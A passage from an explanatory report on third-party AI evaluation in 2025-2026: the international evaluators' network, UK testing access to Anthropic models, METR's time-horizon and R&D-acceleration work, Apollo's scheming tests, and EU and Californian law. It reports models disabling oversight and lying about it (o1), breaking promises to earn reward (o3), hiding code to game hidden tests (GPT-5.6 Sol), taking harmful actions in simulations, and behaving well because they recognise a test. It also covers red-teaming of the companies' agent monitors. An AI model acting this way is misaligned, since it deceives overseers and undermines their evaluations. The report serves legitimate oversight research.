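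Members met again in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. Afterwards the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the group was now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator of the network, which the United States had chaired at its launch, and all ten members stayed. Ministers attributed the new name to "evolving priorities" and spoke mostly of public trust and the adoption of AI. Australia, Canada and Singapore still have bodies called AI safety institutes, although the network dropped "safety" from its name.

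The network's new name describes its work fairly well. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what members agreed on in San Diego: evaluators should state what a test is for, explain their methods so that others can repeat it, check the transcripts for faults, report their uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. Members left open whether an evaluation should rest on a risk model, a theory of how what the test measures could lead to real-world harm. This is a large gap for a network that originally had "safety" in its name, because without such a theory evaluators can learn little about danger from a score.

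They also left open how much evaluators should publish. By the time the network met in Seoul in July 2026, the Canadian institute had proposed that evaluators be as transparent as possible about aims and methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or jailbreak a model. About a month before the meeting, the US administration had reportedly told its own institute to stop issuing public reports on leading models, and the network had no means of objecting.

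The network's first best-practice document, written chiefly for third-party evaluators, coincided with the Seoul meeting. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as covering how to choose objectives and benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and log and debug the tests. Members plan to turn to agents next.

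In 2024 the British and American institutes ranked o1 differently against earlier models, partly because each used its own tasks. Guidance like this can help, because common methods would make such disagreements easier to interpret. But the network cannot require a company to hand over a model, require a member to publish, or stop a release because of a bad result.

Two members of the network can still do substantial work together when they don't need anyone's permission. In July 2026, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. The institutes need the developers' consent to test those closed models.

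### Mythos 5.1 and the White House

In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the British institute access to its new model, Mythos 5.1. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models.

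An explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which has also been drawing the American institute closer to the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

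The request may not explain Anthropic's decision. The company said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected American organisations, and that the institute had still tested it. The July incident may have played a part, since Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards. Anthropic still allowed some outside testing, and reported that METR had tested the new models and that the findings were consistent with its own view of how much they speed up AI research.

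The timing was unfortunate because Mythos 5.1 succeeded the model that had caused most of the trouble in July. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. This may be a large improvement, or the model may have behaved better because it recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about which explanation accounted for the better behaviour of newer models. Outside testers can do little to settle that question for a model they don't have.

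The White House had asked for a delay rather than a permanent ban, but for pre-deployment testing a delay can have the same effect. The institute's most thorough tests take several weeks, and if the American review uses up the time before release, the British cannot report problems in time for the developer to fix them.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed the Telegraph's account that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported only that American developers could now share models early without coming into conflict with the administration. It is unclear whether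 testing has resumed. The institute's blog listed no new pre-release evaluation between the reversal and 26 October, but this is weak evidence because two weeks is a short time and the institute publishes only a selection of its results.

The institute had always needed the companies' consent. The September request showed that it also needs the consent of their home government, and that a British minister can sometimes regain that consent by lobbying. Narayan was preparing to say in a speech on 12 October that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves, and to announce amendments to a cybersecurity bill. As Butcher describes them, the amendments would tighten the requirement that companies running critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches, but a developer could still refuse to give the institute a model.

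## METR and Apollo Research: testing without a government mandate

METR and Apollo Research are not government bodies, so they had no official name or remit to lose after the Paris summit. Like the British and American institutes, they can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Both have grown since the summit, METR through donations and Apollo partly through venture capital. METR has also gone from testing nearly finished models for a few weeks to working inside a developer's offices.

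### METR and the time horizon

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is an American nonprofit that became independent of its parent, the Alignment Research Center, in December 2023. It describes its purpose as understanding whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents "are on track to lose control of them". Most of its tests have measured what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous research. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might do things nobody intended and whether anyone would notice.

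Donations from foundations and individuals pay for nearly all of METR's work. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts extensive free use of their models. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office on loss-of-control risk. The British institute also funds METR, which is slightly awkward because that institute wanted METR to review its July 2026 incident.

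METR now refuses donations from individual employees of AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once said on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR would accept them if the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. It can better afford to refuse them now that it has raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. That is several times the American institute's annual allocation.

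METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, which researchers measure or, where they have no measurement, estimate. They run the model on a set of software tasks and find its time horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length.

Suppose a model completes 80% of the tasks that take a person half an hour, 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its time horizon is two hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The model may need only minutes to do a two-hour task. It could not safely replace a person for two hours, since it fails half of the tasks of that length.

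By early 2026, METR's tests were becoming too easy to measure the strongest models' time horizons precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the second number literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the test suite contained few very long tasks and the model had nearly exhausted it. Much stronger models have come out since.

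### From testing o3 to working inside Anthropic

METR's test of OpenAI's o3, published in April 2025, was typical of pre-release tests at the time. METR had access to early versions of o3 and a smaller model for about three weeks. It estimated o3's time horizon at roughly an hour and a half and caught the model trying to cheat in 1 to 2% of attempts. METR reported working in "a relatively short time" and with only simple agent software, so a bigger effort might have produced higher scores. It also thought that testing capabilities before release was not enough to manage the risks, as it had argued since before the Paris summit.

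For GPT-5 that August, OpenAI also let METR see the model's reasoning and answered a checklist of questions about how it had made the model. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR's Lucas Sato later wrote that the public version left out details of the checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning, and context about an interim report, and that none of this had affected the conclusions.

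Access widened again in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part that February and March. It assessed whether AI agents used inside the companies might escape the companies' control. METR tested internal models and read non-public evidence. The companies decided which of that evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Separately, METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

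On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

METR published the main result three weeks later. It had spent more than eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

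They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The main public support for this is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

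The public evidence alone is suggestive but inconclusive. METR had better evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

That is a serious reason, particularly for anyone who fears a race, but readers still cannot check some important claims. For example, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He praised the company for allowing the investigation and thought Congress should see the full report.

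Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) nevertheless used METR's estimate to bring forward their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

The access also let METR see Anthropic's private estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research, which no test of a finished model could have revealed. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic had put the speed-up at less than double. The private version was more hesitant, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It gave a central estimate just below two and described exceeding two as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic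 risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

### Apollo and the search for hidden goals

Apollo Research started in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers. Rethink Priorities, an existing charity, was its fiscal sponsor, which meant that Apollo operated under the charity's legal status. Its early funding was philanthropic and included a $2,178,700 grant from Open Philanthropy.

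In January 2026, Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It said demand for its work was growing too fast for a nonprofit to meet (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised a first round of investment led by the venture firm 50Y and began building a product that monitors AI coding agents. Philanthropy still pays for some of its research and its policy work.

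This creates a conflict of interest that METR does not have. Apollo is offering the product first to companies that lead in building or using AI agents, which could include the developers whose models it evaluates. To protect its mission, Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put that mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters who relied on METR's estimate, holds the first of these seats. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially. Whether Apollo can meet the second condition will depend on how much developers pay it.

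Apollo specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. For its test of o1 in 2024, Apollo gave the model a goal and a routine task, and planted files showing that its developers were monitoring it and would shut it down for pursuing that goal. o1 tried to switch off the monitoring in about 5% of runs, and usually denied it when questioned afterwards. Such a contrived scenario can show that a model is capable of scheming, but gives little evidence of how often it would scheme in ordinary use.

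These tests lose much of their value when a model recognises them, because good behaviour could equally mean that the model has no hidden goals or that it has them and is behaving well for the examiners. Apollo had this problem in January 2026 when it tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's safety documentation for the model, Apollo found no serious misbehaviour but gave no formal assessment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

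In July 2026, researchers from Apollo and OpenAI tried a way around the problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which studied a related fault called reward-seeking. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and the model may learn to seek high scores instead of doing what users or developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

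The researchers therefore had to make the model believe that the grader wanted something different from what the users or developers wanted. If they stated this conflict in the prompt, the model might realize it was being tested. In one transcript they picked out, GPT-5.5 treated such a conflict as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. So they instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of fake memos, news articles and style guides, in which the grader preferred one thing and the users or developers preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy of the model on a set of documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies behave differently, the researchers can tell whose wishes the model follows.

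Most of the preferences concerned trivial coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks, because neither choice is right. As a check, the researchers trained three versions of an open model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

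They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that had no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. In one task, the model had promised to be honest and could finish the work only by breaking its promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

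The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the 9% figure is more informative. Much of the model's honesty seems to have depended on what it thought would earn reward. The finding applies to coding tasks and a model without safety training, not to the o3 that the public used. The fake documents may also have changed the model in ways the researchers did not intend.

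The problem also occurs in finished models. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, the model hid code in its submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. Højmark and colleagues note that METR detected more cheating from the model than from any other public model it had run with the same agent software. A capability score is hard to interpret if the model earned part of it by cheating.

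### The independence objection

The Apollo study needed unfinished versions of o3, which only OpenAI could supply, and several of its authors work for OpenAI. Such ties raise the main objection to private evaluators, which is that they need developers' permission to do their best work and so have a reason not to offend them. Barnes conceded in her fundraising post that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

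The agreements can leave a developer with a lot of power over a review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. But even an unused veto can influence a reviewer, and if a company did use one, the public might never hear of the review. METR had also admitted, after an earlier review in 2025, that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

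METR's record is its best evidence against the idea that evaluators must be gentle to keep their access. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that the risks from automated research were low and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). It objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic then gave METR deeper access than before, though one company's response doesn't prove that criticism is always safe.

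The agreement with Anthropic also lets METR disclose that redactions exist and whether its findings depend on them. Readers of the November assessment therefore at least know that evidence is missing and what kind of evidence it is.

Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argued for a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She wrote that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own view and companies find it harder to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. She accepted that some redactions were unavoidable. Even so, METR's assessment six weeks later fell well short of her standard, because readers had to trust METR's judgment on the evidence that had persuaded it most.

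In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught an incident that year involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It called for embedded evaluators who would have the same access as employees and report publicly on specific safety claims. Such evaluators would depend less on what the company chooses to show them but more on its willingness to keep giving them access, a dependence that only a legal right to enter and to publish would remove.

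### Outside evaluation in European and Californian law

The closest thing to such a right is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate those models, but does not require them to use outside evaluators.

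Signatories to the code's safety chapter, who include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, promise outside tests in addition to their own. They must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. A company can skip the outside test if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. If it finds nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

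After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules on conduct and disclosure. This would partly answer the objection about independence, although the company still chooses the evaluators.

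California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires much less. Its main duties apply to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Before they release a new frontier model, they must also report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that used no third-party evaluators could comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

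The law has created some demand for evaluators, mostly in Europe, where METR also has a contract with the AI Office, but it does not seem to be the main reason for METR's new access. Anthropic linked that access to a promise it had made the month before and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Cotra attributes the wider interest in outside checks to the misalignment incidents of 2026 and the apparent acceleration of AI progress.

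Neither text would have settled the dispute over the November assessment. The European code lets companies leave sensitive commercial information out of what they publish. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets if the company describes and justifies them and keeps the unredacted version for five years.
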